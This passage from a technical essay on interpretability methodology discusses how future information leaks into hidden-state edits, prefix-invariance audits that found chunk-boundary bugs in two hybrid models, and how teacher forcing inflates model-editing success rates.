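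The evaluation therefore uses a separate probe, trained on different data, to test whether the edited state now looks plural, and another to test whether an unrelated property has stayed the same. On a collection of Wikipedia sentences, HDMI scored 0.94 out of 1 for the intended change in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.81 for leaving the other property alone. These scores are better evidence than the word the edit was fitted to produce, but they are not fully independent of it. In the last layer, a state may look plural to the probe largely because it favours plural verbs, which is what the edit was fitted to achieve.

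HDMI also receives more information than the methods it is compared with. For each test sentence, it gets both forms of the verb, such as "lock" and "locks". The other methods get only the instruction to switch from singular to plural and a direction learned from other sentences. HDMI's use of the verb isn't leakage if the verb is part of the request, but it makes the comparison uneven.

A look-ahead version extends the method to later words. The user supplies an edited copy of a text, and the method compares it with the original over a set number of upcoming positions. Wherever the two differ, it adds the logit of the new word minus that of the old one to its objective. It estimates these later logits by running the model forward on a probability-weighted mixture of words at each step, so that gradients can flow back to the current state. The method uses the words the user wants at later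 positions, but it does not use hidden states from a run on the edited text.

When the user changed "was" to "were" in "he was upset", the model wrote "we were upset". The user never asked for "we", so its appearance is more informative than that of "were". It indicates that the model links the verb to its subject strongly enough for a gradient to pass between them. But the method carried the information backwards, so the example does not show that the unedited model prepares its verb in advance. In another example, changing "his" to "her" left "the boy" as the subject, and the next sentence began with "She". Khorasani and colleagues give only examples for the look-ahead version. They argue that the scores for plain HDMI also apply to it, although those scores concern only the next word.

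A researcher can also keep the answer out of the edit from the start. Suppose a prompt lists Italy with Rome and Spain with Madrid, and ends with "France". The hidden state at the end may contain both the task of naming capitals and the answer "Paris". If the researcher copies this state into a run on "France" alone and the model outputs "Paris", either the task or the answer in the copied state could be responsible. Extracting the state from a list that ends with a different country, such as "Japan", is safer. If the model then outputs "Paris" when given "France", the copied state supplied the task and the model computed the answer from "France". If it outputs "Tokyo", the copied state contained the answer for "Japan".

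### Checking a fitted edit

The most basic precaution is to keep all cases built from the same source example together, in either the fitting set or the test set. CausalGym, a collection of grammatical tests, contains pairs of prompts such as "John walked because" and "Jane walked because", which should be followed by "he" and "she". Khorasani and colleagues make two cases from each pair, one for each direction of change, so the counterfactual prompt of one case is the factual prompt of the other. If a random split puts one case in the fitting set and the other in the test set, the fit has already used the run that the test should withhold.

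How training and test data should be separated depends on the claim. Keeping both members of each pair in the same set is enough for a claim about new sentences with familiar names, but a claim about names in general requires test names that were not used in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear map on entirely new names, its accuracy fell from near-perfect to a low level, because the earlier scores had depended on names used in training.

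The researcher should then fix every choice before looking at the test results, including the directions, the layer, the strength, the token position, the random seed and the rule for when to stop fitting. Khorasani and colleagues divide their data into three parts for this purpose. They use one part to tune the methods and train any probe that an edit relies on, another to train the probes that measure the outcome, and the last only for the final scores. A researcher who changes the method in response to a disappointing test result needs a new test set, because the old one has become part of the fitting data.

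Refitting with shuffled targets can reveal two problems. The researcher randomly assigns the correct outcomes to the wrong cases and repeats the whole fit. A high score on the fitting cases then means that the map can memorise, because there is nothing else to learn. The score on the test cases should fall to chance. If it doesn't, related cases are probably on both sides of the split. The test can detect this only if related cases receive the same wrong target, because otherwise the shuffling removes the link between them.

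Shuffling can't detect a map that learns a general rule of its own. *CausalGym* (2024) therefore includes a control task that keeps the rule but changes the answers. It replaces "he" and "she" with "dog" and "give", always using the same word for the same gender. There is no reason to expect a language model to turn gender into either word, so a method that succeeds on the control does so through its own flexibility. Subtracting the method's effect on the control from its effect on the original task adjusts for this flexibility.

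For the untrained-network baseline, the researcher should repeat the entire fit on an untrained network, using the same kind of map, the same data and the same amount of training for the map. A trained network's score of 95% means little if the untrained network also reaches 95%, and much more if the untrained network stays near chance. But the difference between the two scores doesn't exactly measure what the model learned. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before it, possibly because training had made information about the input harder for the map to access.

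Limiting the map's capacity addresses the cause more directly, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose the limit and point out that research on probes never settled the same question. A linear map may miss information that the model stores non-linearly, while a very flexible one will find an algorithm in any model. Using a linear map doesn't guarantee a valid result either, since their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. A researcher can at least report the score for maps of increasing size. In the largest Pythia model, simpler and simpler maps sufficed as training went on, and this trend is more informative about the model than the largest map's perfect score.

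### What held-out cases answer

If an edit works on cases that played no part in the fit, its success can't be due to memorised test outcomes, provided that the split is clean and the researcher made every choice beforehand. The edit can't contain an outcome that the researcher never used, so its success must come from something that holds across cases. Held-out success is also enough to show that someone can compute a working edit from a request, because each success is an instance of doing so.

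Success on held-out cases is not enough to support a claim about how the model works. Sutter and colleagues' maps performed well on held-out sentences even with untrained models, so what held across cases was a property of the map. Testing on new names revealed that particular map's failure, but a map that had learned the rule for all names would have passed. Only a test on the untrained network would then have shown that the rule came from the map and not the model.

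The rollout in the disc world offers some protection against leakage, since the edit acts once and the model has to produce the next 12 steps alone. A flexible enough map could still predict the collision itself and choose a state that leads to the right path. Liu and Chen's weighted sums of 12 numbers are far too simple to work out when two discs will meet. If the discs collide at the right time after such an edit, the map cannot have calculated that time.

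## Testing whether the model itself reads ahead

A construction procedure can use information from the future even when neither its code nor its fitting data leaks that information. Many procedures read the model's factual hidden state at the anchor. If that state depends on inputs after the anchor, so does any edit computed from it.

Researchers usually give a language model the whole text in one pass, because the model can compute all positions in parallel. If the text has 100 tokens and the anchor is at token 40, the state there depends only on tokens 1 to 40 in a correctly built model. If a bug lets token 90 influence that state, the equation B(p, q) = B(p, q′) still holds, because the state counts as a permitted input, but p now contains information about token 90. As with requests that carry withheld information, the remedy is to count the step that produces the state as part of B.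 The edit must then stay the same when the later tokens change.

Future information can leak into a rollout even when the procedure that builds the edit never reads the model's state. Liu and Chen compute their edit from 12 numbers, but they add it to the factual state and start the rollout from the sum, so any future information in that state would enter the rollout too. Their recurrent network avoids this because it computes the state at step 7 before it receives anything from step 8, and they also supply no observations after the anchor. The risk arises when a model processes a whole sequence at once.

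### Prefix invariance

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, call the required property prefix invariance. If two sequences agree up to and including position t, the model must compute the same hidden state at t for both, in every layer ℓ:

x<sub>0</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub> = x′<sub>0</sub>, …, x′<sub>t</sub> ⇒ h<sub>ℓ</sub>(x)<sub>t</sub> = h<sub>ℓ</sub>(x′)<sub>t</sub>

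This is noninterference again, with later tokens in place of the secret commands and earlier states in place of what the ordinary user sees.

Trading software needs the same property, since a signal for a given day may use prices only up to that day. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a test that changes every price after a chosen date and requires all signals up to that date to stay the same. It can catch bugs even when no line of the code refers to a later date. For example, a formula might look up the price 200 days earlier, which on day 50 means day −150. The Python library NumPy counts negative positions back from the end of a list, so the formula returns a price from the future.

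In a transformer, the usual safeguard against reading ahead is the attention mask, which gives later tokens zero weight when a layer combines information across positions. Kim and colleagues argue that a correct mask does not prove that the model cannot read ahead, as practitioners often conclude, because the mask governs only one operation. For example, another operation might subtract the average over all positions, turning the values (1, 2, 3) into (−1, 0, 1). If the last value changes to 9, the result is (−3, −2, 5), so the first two positions change even though the mask is correct. State-space models such as Mamba have no mask to inspect, since they carry a fixed-size state from token to token, much as a recurrent network does. Hybrid models combine such layers with attention.

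### The two-pass audit

To test prefix invariance, Kim and colleagues run the model twice:

1. They draw a random sequence of tokens and make a copy that differs only in the last token.
2. They run the model on both sequences and record the output of every layer. They turn off caching, the reuse of stored results from earlier calls, so that both runs follow the same path through the code.
3. For each layer, they find the largest difference between the two runs at any position before the last.
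4. They report the first layer where this difference exceeds a threshold, usually one millionth.

In a correct model, both runs perform the same arithmetic on the same numbers at the earlier positions, so the difference should be exactly zero. Kim and colleagues confirmed this bit for bit on four models. On a model with 135 million parameters, the audit took at most half a second on an ordinary processor.

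How a leak affects an edit depends on which layer each is in. If the leak begins in layer 20 and the edit acts on layer 10, the state at the anchor does not depend on later tokens, but the computation after the edit can. If the edit acts on layer 25, the state at the anchor already depends on later tokens.

To check that the audit works, Kim and colleagues planted faults in eight public models, including transformers, a state-space model and hybrids. They used eight kinds of fault, such as replacing each position's output with that of the next position, or adding the average over the whole sequence. They placed each kind of fault in an early, a middle and a late layer of each model, for a total of 192 trials. The audit identified the correct layer in all of them.

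These faults were easy to detect because each acted at full strength on one layer's output and left all earlier layers unchanged. The result shows that the method applies to very different architectures, but not how many naturally occurring bugs it would find. With much weaker faults, the audit still detected a leak but could place it in too late a layer. In one hybrid model, with the fault at a tenth of full strength or less, the audit pointed to layer 11 when the fault was in layer 8.

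### Other ways to look for the same fault

Kim and colleagues compared the audit with other checks on 96 of these faults, in four of the models:

| Check | Faults found | Correct layer identified |
|---|---|---|
| Two-pass audit | 96 | 96 |
| Gradient check | 96 | 96 |
| Two passes, comparing only the final logits | 96 | 0 |
| Trying three other last tokens, comparing logits | 96 | 0 |
| Shuffled suffix | 71 | 0 |
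| Mask inspection | 0 | 0 |

Mask inspection could not detect any of the planted faults, because they change a layer's output and leave every mask as it was. Its score of zero therefore doesn't measure how often real bugs lie in the mask, where inspection might find them. One of the three bugs that led Kim and colleagues to develop the audit was a hand-written attention layer that attended equally far in both directions.

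The shuffled-suffix check scrambles the second half of a text and measures whether the model's predictions of the first half change. It missed 25 faults, 24 of them because they reached only one position ahead. The model predicts the last token of the first half from the position just before it, so a one-position leak lets that prediction depend on the last token itself, which the check does not shuffle. The measured change for these 24 faults was exactly zero, so no threshold would have caught them. The remaining fault produced a change below the chosen threshold.

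A gradient check uses derivatives instead of a second run. Kim and colleagues sum the logits at the earlier positions and compute the gradient of this sum with respect to each layer's output at the later positions. The gradient is non-zero for layers before the leak, because a later layer still mixes their outputs into earlier positions, and zero from the leaking layer onward. The leaking layer is therefore the one immediately after the last layer with a non-zero gradient.

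For an edit, a researcher can start the same calculation from the state at the anchor and see which later inputs influence it. The method needs more memory, and every operation along the way must have a usable derivative. A zero derivative is also weaker evidence than a zero in the two-pass audit, because some operations pass on information even though their slope is zero almost everywhere, such as one that outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 for all others.

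A researcher who only needs to know whether the model reads ahead can compare final logits. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their audit detects no more faults than this simpler check, and that its advantage is finding the layer where a fault occurs.

### Leaks at chunk boundaries

The audit also found a bug that nobody had planted. To run quickly, many state-space models split a sequence into chunks. The comments in burn_mamba's *minimal.rs*, one implementation of the method, divide the work into four steps:

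1. Compute each chunk's output from its own tokens.
2. Compute the state that each chunk leaves behind.
3. Pass these states along from chunk to chunk.
4. Convert the states passed along into further output.

Only the third step connects the chunks, and it must run in the right direction. Kim and colleagues read six implementations in version 5.7.0 of transformers, a widely used Python library, and found that two of them, for the hybrid models Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, summed over the wrong axis in this step.

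The printed code shows how later tokens affect earlier outputs. Suppose a text fills two chunks, and the first leaves a state of 10. The second chunk should start from 10, but the faulty code starts it from 10 × (1 + d), where d is the fraction of an old state that survives the second chunk. Every token in the second chunk affects d. If changing the last token lowers d from 0.5 to 0.4, the second chunk's starting state falls from 15 to 14, which changes the outputs at earlier positions in that chunk. The first chunk is unaffected because its starting state is zero, which stays zero when multiplied by the wrong factor.

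Zamba2 uses chunks of 256 tokens, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists as the default. When Kim and colleagues changed token 400 in a sequence of 512, the logits changed from position 256 onwards, by up to 0.011. Nemotron-H, with eight billion parameters, uses chunks of 128. When they changed its last token, the difference in earlier logits was exactly zero for sequences of 64, 127 and 128 tokens, but 0.74 for a sequence of 192. Replacing the faulty lines of code with the standard calculation reduced the difference to exactly zero in both models.

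An audit with 48 tokens cannot detect this, because the whole sequence fits into the first chunk. Kim and colleagues used that length for their first survey, but they now require a test sequence longer than any chunk, attention window or similar unit in the model. One extra token is not enough, because with 257 tokens Zamba2's second chunk contains only the changed token, which the audit excludes from the comparison. The model appeared clean at that length, and the shortest sequence that could reveal the leak has 258 tokens.

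The defect is in the library's plain PyTorch version of the calculation, which runs when certain optional GPU packages are missing, as they are on any machine without a GPU. Kim and colleagues could not test the faster version. A separate copy of the Nemotron-H code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, contains the correct summation. Whether the model leaks may therefore depend on which code a researcher loads, so a report on an edit should state the library version and which code path ran.

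Kim and colleagues count the faulty lines in the two models as one copied error because the lines are identical, and they make no claim about how common such errors are. They work at VIDRAFT, a company in Seoul that releases its own models, and their paper is a preprint. They say they reported the Zamba2 defect to the library's maintainers, but nobody appears to have confirmed it independently. The evidence for the defect is still fairly strong. They predicted the Nemotron-H leak from the source code before running the model, the leak starts exactly where the code implies, and correcting the code removes it. Anyone with the stated version can repeat the test.

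### Checking a result of zero

A difference of zero can also mean that the test failed. Three models in the Falcon-H1 family showed no difference in any layer, even after Kim and colleagues planted faults in them. As loaded on the computer they used, the models produced identical outputs for different inputs, so no audit based on changing a token could have found a fault.

Kim and colleagues therefore accept a clean result only if the audit also detects a fault planted in the same loaded model. This is a positive control, a deliberately planted fault that a working test must catch. They could not run it on some models because their fault-planting code cannot handle the format of those models' layer outputs. They treat clean results from those models as provisional.

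A very small difference may be only rounding error. Two other hybrids, Jamba and Granite, showed differences of about 0.00001. To check these, Kim and colleagues added noise of increasing size to the input at a later position and measured the response at earlier positions. As the noise grew from 0.0001 to 1, the response in Zamba2 grew from 0.000025 to 0.0075. Granite's stayed near 0.000013 and Jamba's never rose above about 0.000015, so they concluded that neither was a leak. A response that does not grow with the noise is unlikely to carry information an edit could use, although a repeatable difference still means that the later input affected the earlier arithmetic, if only through rounding.

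Caching can also hide a fault. SemanticDiff's *[Qwen3.5] Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* records a repair to the same library's code for another language model. When the model received several new tokens along with stored results from earlier tokens, some layers ignored the stored state and started from zero. The output at a position then depended on whether later tokens arrived in the same call. An audit with caching turned off would not run this code. If an experiment stores the results for a prompt and continues from there, the researcher should audit it that way too.

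Changing the last token of a single test sequence may not expose every violation, although Kim and colleagues describe it as enough. If the model leaks only the first token of the next chunk, the test will miss the leak unless the changed token is in that position. One random sequence can also miss a leak that only unusual inputs trigger, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

A more direct test for a particular edit uses the actual test prompts. The researcher replaces everything after the anchor with other text of the same length and checks whether the state at the anchor in the edited layer changes. If it does, the researcher can cut off the prompt at the anchor before computing the state, so that the model has no later tokens to use.

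### Models that use both directions by design

Some models fail the audit without having a bug. A diffusion language model typically starts with blanks at every position and fills them in over several rounds. In each round, the state at one position can depend on words anywhere in the text, so past and future are defined by the order of the rounds rather than the order of the words. A state in round 3 may use a word at the end of the text if the model filled it in during round 2. But if the researcher supplies a finished text with one word blanked out, the state at the blank can depend on everything that follows, and an edit computed from that state is built with access to the continuation.

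Video encoders raise the same issue. They convert a clip into states for patches, each covering a small square of the image over a short time. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, study two such encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Both are trained to predict hidden parts of a clip, and attention can connect patches from earlier and later frames.

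One data set pairs possible videos with impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or change shape. The two versions of a scene differ only at a single breakpoint frame. If an encoder uses the whole clip, its states for frames before the breakpoint can already differ between the versions. An edit built from those earlier states may therefore contain information about the impossible event. Comparing the states frame by frame would show how far back that information has spread.

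### What an edit "at time t" means in a video model

Recent edits to video models mostly do not act at a single moment of the video. Joseph and colleagues change the direction in which an encoder represents a ball as moving. Their linear probes mainly use states averaged over the whole clip, and the ball travels in a straight line, so the probe's direction describes the clip rather than one frame. At layer 8, changing the state along a single probe direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the target, while using all the probe directions brought it within half a degree. This result concerns how the encoder represents motion and does not show that a change at one moment alters what happens next.

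*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) adds the same vector to every patch of a 16-frame clip. The vector comes from a probe that separates possible from impossible videos, and is meant to shift the model's judgement between the two. The edit isn't tied to a particular time, and the encoder produces no video, so there are no later events to observe. Alam measures the effect with the same layer-5 probe. Adding a large enough multiple of the probe's own weights to layer 5 must raise the probe's score, whatever the encoder has learned. Edits in layers 6 to 11 had no effect on the score because they come after the layer that the probe reads. This pattern therefore cannot be evidence of where the model represents physics, although Alam interprets it that way.

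*What, Where, and How* (2026) uses a later frame on purpose. It takes V-JEPA 2's features for two moments in a clip, **f**<sub>a</sub> and the later **f**<sub>b</sub>, and moves from one to the other in N − 1 equal steps:

step = (**f**<sub>b</sub> − **f**<sub>a</sub>) / (N − 1)

This is a reasonable way to test whether the path between the two is straight. If it were used as an edit meant to cause what happens at moment b, it would break the rule against later data, because the formula includes **f**<sub>b</sub>.

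In video diffusion models, an edit made early in generation is not an edit to an early moment in the clip, because these models start from noise and refine all frames together. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) steers a rolling ball to the right by changing the hidden state during the first, noisiest part of this process. It uses only random seeds for which the ball would otherwise roll left, and keeps the seed fixed, so if the ball now rolls right, the edit must be the cause. But the model is already refining the whole clip, including its last frame, when the edit is made.

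An edit "at time t" could therefore mean a change to the patches that show frame t, or a change at step t of the refinement. In the first case, the edited state may depend on later frames, and the edit can affect earlier ones. In the second, the order of the refinement steps is unrelated to the order of events in the video.

To come closer to the disc experiment, a researcher would have to give the encoder only the frames up to t, edit the resulting state, and have another network predict the rest. V-JEPA 2 includes a predictor trained to forecast the representations of hidden or future patches, which could serve as that network. But the encoder may represent a shortened clip differently from a complete one, so a direction found on complete clips would need to be tested again on shortened ones.

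## What the model reads after the edit

A researcher can build an edit from permitted inputs alone and still credit it with an outcome it didn't cause. After the anchor, the evaluation code runs the model forward, and the same code usually holds the correct continuation for scoring. If some of that continuation reaches the model during the run, the output can follow the counterfactual even though the edit had very little effect.

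### Four ways to supply the outcome

The most obvious leak occurs when the model receives later observations from the counterfactual run. Suppose it receives the one for step 10 in the disc world. With the largest requested change, an unobstructed disc is by then about 0.2 units from its factual position, and the observation contains its new position and velocity. The model can use these to correct its state, so its rollout would move to the counterfactual course even if the edit were zero. An observation from the factual run would instead pull the rollout back toward the factual course, making a good edit look weak.

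Teacher forcing means feeding the model the correct earlier outputs while scoring it on later ones. A language model then continues from the correct words rather than its own. In a world model that predicts each position from its last prediction, teacher forcing replaces that prediction with the true position, which removes the accumulated error at every step.

Repeating the edit can also produce a lasting effect that the model would not produce by itself. Suppose an edit adds 1 to a number that the model halves at every step. After 12 steps, almost nothing is left of a single edit, but if the code adds 1 again after each step, the number stays close to 2. This is a fair test of continuous steering if every addition comes from the request alone, though it doesn't show that the model carries the change forward. If the code instead recomputes the addition from the counterfactual run at each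 step, it supplies the outcome 12 times.

Finally, the code can reset some variables to their correct values, for example to stop errors in the unedited disc from spoiling the rollout. But once the discs have collided, the unedited disc's correct path depends on when and how they collided. A reset also improves the score directly. Liu and Chen report rollout error as the root mean squared error over both discs. If the two discs had equal errors, holding one at its correct values would cut this error by 29%, even if the other moved no more accurately than before.

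### A record for every run

To rule out such help, Liu and Chen require the following record for every scored run:

| Count | Required value |
|---|---|
| Transitions | 12 |
| Decoded states | 13 |
| Observations read after the anchor | 0 |
| Teacher-forcing steps | 0 |
| State resets | 0 |
| Future-oracle reads (uses of privileged data about the future) | 0 |

The 13 decoded states are the anchor and the 12 states that follow it. A run with a wrong record counts as a failure and stays in the denominator, so nobody can raise the success rate by dropping it. Its whole group of test cases also fails, because every run in a group has to meet these requirements.

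Liu and Chen rule out repeated edits in their description of the rollout, but the record has no separate count of edits. Adding a line for that count, with a required value of 1, would fix this.

Such counts are only as reliable as the code that records them. A counter inside the function that normally loads observations will stay at zero if another part of the program reads them directly from memory. A programmer might also have written the zeros into the record as constants. Liu and Chen list the required values but do not explain how their code obtains them.

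A researcher can check the counts by corrupting the later inputs:

1. Run the edited rollout and save the decoded states.
2. Replace everything after the anchor that the rollout code could reach with data from another test case.
3. Repeat the rollout with the same edit and random seed. The decoded states should be identical.
4. As a positive control, deliberately pass one later observation to the model. The counter should now read 1, and the decoded states should change.

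These steps apply the noninterference condition to the rollout instead of the edit. The researcher has to compare decoded states rather than scores, because a score may legitimately change when the reference trajectory changes.

The choice of replacement values matters. Programmers often use NaN ("not a number") for such checks, since almost any arithmetic that includes it returns NaN. In the disc model, this could raise a false alarm. At each step, the model computes part of its state as

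**m** = v **m**<sub>obs</sub> + (1 − v) **m**<sub>pred</sub>

where **m**<sub>obs</sub> uses the observation, **m**<sub>pred</sub> uses only the model's own state, and v is 1 if the disc is visible and 0 if it is not. When v is 0, any ordinary number in **m**<sub>obs</sub> drops out, but 0 × NaN is still NaN. Code that follows this formula literally would fail the check even though no real observation could affect the result. Wrong but ordinary values avoid the problem.

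Corrupting stored data will not reveal a reset that calculates the correct values afresh. Liu and Chen's evaluation includes the simulator because one of its measures replays each step to check that the predicted motion is physically consistent. If the rollout code called the same simulator to reset a disc, it would not use the stored future. To test for this, the researcher can make the simulator return false positions until the rollout finishes, then restore it for scoring.

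### A three-token answer

In language models, teacher forcing is convenient because it needs only one pass. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it, the code appends the correct answer to the question and reads off the model's prediction for every answer token at once. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the two ways of predicting token j as follows, where x is the question and y* the correct answer:

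- teacher forcing: ŷ<sub>j</sub> = the most probable token given x and y*<sub>1</sub>, …, y*<sub>j−1</sub>
- free generation: ŷ<sub>j</sub> = the most probable token given x and ŷ<sub>1</sub>, …, ŷ<sub>j−1</sub>

Suppose an edit should make a model answer a question with a three-token name. With the correct earlier tokens supplied, the model predicts the first token correctly in 40% of cases and each of the other two in 90%, for an average token accuracy of (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.73. In free generation, the model must get all three tokens right to produce the name, which happens in 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.32 of cases if correct predictions are independent across tokens. If they are not independent, the share can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

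The high rates for the later tokens may have little to do with the edit. A model that has just read "Wilhelm Conrad" can often predict "Röntgen" from what it learned in training.

Most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.32 comes from combining teacher forcing with an average over tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, the forced and free runs agree until the first mistake, so the free run produces the whole name exactly when all three forced predictions are correct. Counting only those cases would give 0.32 for the forced run as well. The average is higher because it still includes correct second and third tokens when the first is wrong.

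Even the stricter count supplies the length of the answer, since nobody checks what the model would write after the third token. Adding the end-of-answer marker as a fourth target would test whether the model stops there.

### The model-editing results

Model editing tries to change a fact stored in a language model, usually by altering its weights and not its hidden state, but the scoring problem is the same. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the reported success of these methods depends on the scoring. They tested six methods:

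- FT-M trains the model further on the new answer.
- MEND uses a second network to predict the change in the weights.
- ROME and MEMIT alter weights in layers chosen as the place where the model stores facts.
- GRACE and WISE keep the new facts in an added memory.

They applied these to three open models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, but did not use MEND on Llama-3-8b because it does not fit that architecture. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. The questions came from two established data sets, ZsRE and CounterFact, and a new one, QAEdit. They built QAEdit from ordinary question-answering collections and kept only those QAEdit questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly.

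The usual protocol gives the model only the question, uses teacher forcing, stops at the length of the correct answer and scores the share of matching tokens. In the more realistic protocol, the model reads an instruction and then the question, and it continues from its own tokens until it produces a stop sign such as a full stop or a line break. Another language model then judges the whole answer. Average success fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. The drop was also large on the established data sets, ZsRE and CounterFact, so the new questions in QAEdit cannot be the main cause.

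The two protocols differ in four ways, so Yang and colleagues also varied them separately, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged as a sequence in which each row makes one further change (success in percent, with averages over the five methods added):

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual protocol | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
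| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Judge assesses the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| Model determines where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

Removing the correct tokens lowers the score by 19 points on average, and then removing the correct length lowers it by a further 20. GRACE distorts this comparison because its score can fall almost no further by the time the length changes. For the other four methods, the losses are about 15 points for content and 25 for length.

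The difference is far greater without the instruction. Free generation lowers the average by only 4 points, from 97.1% to 93.1%, while letting the model decide where to stop lowers it by 61, from 90.6% to 29.8%. One of the content and length figures is based on token matches and the other on the judge's verdict, so their sizes are not strictly comparable. Still, Yang and colleagues' emphasis on teacher forcing is justified only if the term includes supplying the answer's length. A forced run makes one prediction per token of the correct answer, so it always stops in the right place.

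Once past the length of the correct answer, the edited models sometimes wrote something false and sometimes only repeated themselves. One answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" repeatedly. Another was asked when April Fools' Day ends and wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The judge is instructed to mark repeated answers as incorrect. That is reasonable for someone who wants a usable answer, but repeating the right name is a different failure from giving the wrong one. Yang and colleagues give examples of both failures without counting them, so the length effect may overstate how often the edit failed to change the fact.

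Their explanation for GRACE, that its collapse comes mainly from errors that follow a correct answer, also fits these figures poorly. With the instruction in place, the judge accepted only 0.3% of GRACE's answers at the correct length, before any extra text could do harm. For this model and data set, the changed prompt is the more likely cause.

### Replies and later measurements

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) accepts that teacher forcing inflates the results but objects to the evaluation that replaces it. Most targets in these data sets have fewer than five tokens, while the new templates often let a model write up to 512. The paper also argues that no score based on output text can show whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model.

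Long outputs can also raise a score. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), edited models generated 20 tokens, and accuracy varied considerably between evaluation methods. For one editor, longer outputs produced more false positives, which are wrong answers that the scoring accepted.

Models that reason before they answer provide a more extreme case. *CRANE* (2026) describes a model that received a picture of the Central Library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, and an edit that named the institution as Brasenose College, Oxford. Teacher forcing gave near-perfect accuracy because it skipped the reasoning and supplied the target. When the model generated freely, it identified the building, rejected the edit in its reasoning and gave the original answer.

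Practice has only partly changed. EasyEdit, the toolkit that Yang and colleagues used to run the editing methods, added their evaluation in March 2025 but kept teacher forcing too. *HoReN* (2026) generates answers freely but fixes their length to the target's and gives credit for partial matches.

It is still unclear how good the methods can become, even with better scoring. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits to the same model, one after another, FT-M averaged 40.5% under the realistic protocol, while the other five methods averaged only about 2.8%. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) has since reported that a reworked form of fine-tuning can handle 100,000 edits.

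### When teacher forcing is the right choice

Teacher forcing is harmless when the claim is about a single next-token distribution. The "Paris" and "Rome" patching example ends with one prediction, so it has no earlier answer tokens to supply. In the three-token example, the first token's rate of 0.4 is the same under both protocols. A researcher can also test how an edit changes the third token after two given ones, as long as the claim is conditional on those two.

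Teacher forcing also works for comparing the probabilities of two fixed texts. A common test of model editing, which *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes, feeds in the old answer and the new one and counts the edit as successful if the model assigns the new one a higher average log-probability per token. Because the test compares only these two answers, an edit passes if the new answer has a probability of 2%, the old one 1% and some third answer 60%, although the model would normally give the third answer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) adds that a model can begin with the new answer and later return to the old one. It therefore counts an edit as successful only if up to 50 freely generated tokens include the new answer and never mention the old one.

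*Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) claims only what its scoring supports. It gives a language model a damaged text followed by instructions that repair it, then measures the probability the model assigns to the next 128 tokens of the original document. The model receives the true earlier tokens throughout, which is appropriate because the test measures how well it predicts a fixed text. For comparison, other runs contain a sham repair of the same kind and size that leaves the text wrong. Because the correct repair is supplied, the study describes this as a test of using an oracle repair, "not autonomous correction".

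## The two-object study: a leakage test among other controls

Liu and Chen list eleven reference runs and controls for their disc study, including the leakage test. They report that the test passed, but not how many cases it covered, what data they replaced or whether it caught a planted leak, so the result alone is weak evidence. The rest of the design provides more evidence because it limits what the construction procedure can compute and compares the procedure's edits with privileged ones.

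### The simulator and the model

Each disc has a radius of 0.25, and the walls keep its centre between −4.75 and 4.75 on both axes. Within a time step, the simulator calculates when the discs will first touch, advances them to that moment, changes their velocities as if they had equal masses and no friction, and then completes the step. The noise in the model's observations has a standard deviation of 0.005 for positions and 0.01 for velocities, well below the smallest requested change of 0.066.

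The model has 496,200 trainable parameters. Its hidden state consists of 64 numbers for each disc and 64 that both share. At each step, a small network passes information between the two discs' parts, and the results update the shared part. No part of the hidden state is set aside for velocity, so researchers have to learn from data which combination of numbers to change.

Liu and Chen trained the model on 4,096 scenes, each with a factual and a counterfactual version, so training included sudden velocity changes of the kind later requested. They also trained models on factual runs alone but did not test addressable edits in them. It remains open whether ordinary prediction training would produce a hidden state that such edits can steer.

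### From 1,024 differences to 52 parameters

For each of the 1,024 fitting cases, Liu and Chen subtract the factual state at the anchor from the native counterfactual state. They stack the differences into a 1,024-by-192 table and apply a singular value decomposition. This finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the differences' total squared length, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the largest share of the remainder, and so on. The first four directions form the basis **U** for the edit.

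They then fit the map that turns a request into a position along those directions. It minimises

Σ ‖**c**<sub>i</sub> − (**W**<sup>T</sup>**x**<sub>i</sub> + **b**)‖² + 0.0001 ‖**W**‖²

where **c**<sub>i</sub> holds the four privileged coefficients for fitting case i, **x**<sub>i</sub> holds its 12 permitted numbers after rescaling, and the last term discourages large weights. With 12 inputs and 4 outputs, the map has 48 weights and 4 constants, or 52 parameters. The basis adds another 768 numbers, but these are the same for every test case in a given model.

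Such a map is very unlikely to be simulating collisions. Its output is the sum of a part that depends on the request and a part that depends on the discs' current state. The same request therefore adds the same numbers to the hidden state whether the discs are about to collide or are moving apart. Calculating a collision takes more than this. If **r** is the vector from one disc's centre to the other's and **v** is their relative velocity, the discs touch after a time τ for which

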